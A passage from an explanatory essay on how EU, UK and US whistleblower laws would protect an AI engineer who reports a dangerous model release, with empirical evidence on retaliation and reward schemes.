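Article 15 of the Directive protects a public disclosure, such as one to the press, if the person has already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, normally three months. The engineer can't wait that long, but she could go to a newspaper immediately if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the breach might be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example by risking irreversible damage. She could also do so if reporting to the authority would expose her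 to retaliation or had little prospect of success.

The engineer's best argument would be that the harm was irreversible, because the company could never recall every copy of a model it had let anyone download. The argument would be weaker if the company kept the model on its own servers, where it could switch off access. The NSPE's ethics board looked for imminent danger before it would approve a breach of confidence, but Article 15 also covers irreversible harm. The engineer would still be taking a risk, because a court would decide months later whether her belief had been reasonable.

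### The United Kingdom

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. The protection covers employees, agency workers and some contractors from their first day at work. Section 43J of the 1996 Act voids contract terms that would block a protected disclosure.

The engineer's report would have to meet the same content test as under section 43J. She could rely on a danger to someone's health or safety without showing that the company has broken the law, but the danger must be already occurring or likely to occur. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. Many AI safety warnings concern a small chance of an enormous disaster. For example, an engineer who thought a model had a 5% chance of helping someone cause an epidemic might have trouble meeting that test. She could add that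 the release would break a legal obligation, if she could identify one.

Telling her manager would be easiest, since a disclosure to an employer has no extra conditions. If she told a regulator, it would have to be on the government's list of prescribed persons, her concern would have to fall within its remit, and she would have to reasonably believe that her information was substantially true. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive and the Information Commissioner, but no regulator on it is known to cover the safety of frontier models in general. If she chose a body without the right remit, her disclosure would have to meet the same tests as one made to a newspaper.

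To be protected when she goes to a newspaper, the engineer in the example must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must act reasonably. Usually she must also have raised the matter with her employer or a prescribed regulator, or reasonably fear that her employer would punish her if she did. She has told her manager, so she meets that condition. The remaining difficulty would be whether she acted reasonably. A tribunal would consider whom she told, how serious the danger was, whether she broke a duty of confidence to a third party such as a customer, and how the company had responded to her earlier warning.

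If the failure is exceptionally serious, British law does not require the engineer to raise it elsewhere first, although her disclosure must still be reasonable. She would be more likely to be protected if she disclosed a summary of the failed test rather than the full set of dangerous prompts and answers. British law is therefore more open to press disclosures than SB 53, but she cannot be sure before she speaks that it will protect her.

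If her employer dismissed her, she would have seven days to ask an employment tribunal to order the employer to keep paying her until the hearing. She would have to show that she was likely to win, and few claimants do. Compensation has no upper limit, but the tribunal could not stop the model's release.

### Why regulators come before newspapers

All these laws make it easier to take a concern to a regulator than to a newspaper, for good reason. A regulator can ask the company for its side, check the test and keep dangerous details secret, and a mistaken warning to a regulator does less damage than a mistaken news story. A newspaper can't compel the company to answer, and nobody can take back a secret once it is published.

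These reasons depend on the regulator being able to act. If it has no power over the model or takes three months to reply, reporting to it gives the engineer legal protection without protecting anyone else. The EU and the UK allow for this by protecting press disclosures more readily when other routes have failed or the danger is grave. SB 53 and the federal bill have no such exception. The Right to Warn letter, in its fourth commitment, asked companies to make one themselves.

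### Whether these laws bind professional bodies

SB 53 would not help the engineer if a professional body tried to expel her or revoke her licence after she made a protected report, because its ban on retaliation applies only to frontier developers. California's general law is broader and binds an employer "or any person acting on behalf of the employer", according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code* (2026). The definition in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* extends this to certain businesses that use another company's workers or share a worksite with it. A society that expelled her at her company's request might count as acting on the company's behalf, but a licensing board that decided independently would not.

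The federal bill would forbid blacklisting only by employers, which it defines as those who pay the person for work. A professional body collects fees from its members and pays them no wages, so it would not count as their employer. New York's section 740 also governs employers.

Britain's Act mainly restricts employers, along with fellow workers and agents whose conduct the employer may be liable for. The Equality Act 2010 goes further by forbidding bodies that grant professional qualifications from discriminating against members or punishing them for complaining about discrimination. No equivalent rule protects a member who reports a danger, but the government could add one if it made the BCS a licensing body.

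The EU Directive comes closest to protecting the engineer. It defines retaliation as any act or omission in a work-related context that is prompted by a report or public disclosure and causes unjustified detriment, without specifying who must commit it. The list of examples in Better Regulation's *Article 19 Prohibition of retaliation* (2019) begins mostly with things an employer does, such as dismissal or demotion. The chapter headed *Protection Measures* also lists "cancellation of a licence or permit" and blacklisting across an industry. An employer can't usually cancel a professional licence, so she could argue that the ban must also cover the bodies that can.

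A professional body could answer that the Directive's preamble mainly describes retaliation by employers, customers and people acting for them, and that "licence or permit" means a business permit. The engineer's reading fits the wording of the articles better, but no known ruling has settled the question for professional discipline. She would also need to meet the Directive's conditions, and could not use it against the body's decision if she had gone to a newspaper too early or had given only an opinion about AI in general.

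A whistleblower law that binds only employers might still help an engineer if her company started the disciplinary case. If a manager reported her to a licensing board for going to the Attorney General, she could argue that the complaint was retaliation by the company. A court might award her damages, but the board could still pursue the case and take away her license. A licensing law for AI engineers would therefore need its own rule that a protected disclosure can't be grounds for discipline.

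### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Legal protection matters because retaliation appears to be common. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, collecting details from interviews, news reports and academic work.

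Beri and Baker found retaliation in at least 17 of the 30 cases (57%), or 20 (67%) if every unclear case involved it. Between 20% and 30% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half of the sample but helped at least five people.

Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43% of cases. In at least 40%, the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report. A ban on retaliation addresses only the fear, so an engineer who was protected but had to report to a powerless regulator would still have a good reason to stay silent.

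Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. This suggests that many people report externally after an internal report fails, so the rules on reporting to regulators and newspapers matter even at a company with a good internal channel.

### Why the known cases mislead

An AI engineer can't use the 57 to 67% figure to estimate her own chance of suffering retaliation, because news coverage skews the sample towards people who suffered for speaking, much as it skews the record of dismissals at AI companies. Suppose 100 employees report a danger and 20 suffer retaliation. If newspapers cover 15 of those 20 cases and only 10 of the other 80, 60% of the covered cases will involve retaliation, although the true rate is 20%.

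The sample could also understate the effect of fear because it includes only people who spoke up, not those whom fear kept silent. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by gathering information on colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing and said nothing, but they found too little to publish as data. They also acknowledge that their method selected reports that succeeded. An employee whose warning had no effect, or who settled quietly with her employer, would rarely appear on a list of notable whistleblowers.

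The cases are also a poor match for AI companies. At least 73% came from the United States, 43% involved government bodies, and the most common industry was intelligence. All of them predate SB 53 and the disputes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Staff at frontier developers may face less risk because competitors want to hire them, or more because they have valuable shares to lose.

A better study would start with everyone who made a report, including people whose cases never became public. California's Attorney General will soon have some of this information. If the office tracked what happened to these people afterward, it could estimate how often retaliation occurs, although it would still miss those who never reported.

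### Evidence on protection and rewards

Few studies isolate the effect of a legal ban on retaliation. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos came close in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), which compared American states as unemployment benefits changed, on the theory that generous benefits make losing a job less costly. When benefits rose, workers made more complaints to the federal regulator of workplace safety. This is good evidence that the cost of retaliation affects whether people report a danger. It does not show that a legal ban works as well as unemployment benefits, since a dismissed worker can claim benefits within weeks but may wait years for a court ruling.

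The evidence on rewards is stronger, though it concerns fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, and the study could count only discovered frauds. But Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that stronger financial incentives led whistleblowers to file more fraud lawsuits and that the government joined a larger share of them, so the extra money did not simply attract weak claims.

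Beri and Baker recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers. They cite a review of experiments in which payments made people more likely to report wrongdoing, although the results conflicted on whether money weakens moral motives. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in their own sample had a moral motive. Only four had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample can't show how well rewards work.

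Rewards also bring in many reports that produce no results. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 whistleblowers. An AI regulator would need enough expert staff to find the engineer's report among the rest before the laboratory releases the model.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalty. If California did the same, a whistleblower would receive between $100,000 and $300,000 from SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, far less than the roughly $1.7 million Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Beri and Baker argue that penalties must exceed what a company expects to gain by breaking the law, and larger penalties would also increase the rewards. But an engineer who warns about a danger that breaks no law would still receive nothing, because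 the company would owe no penalty.
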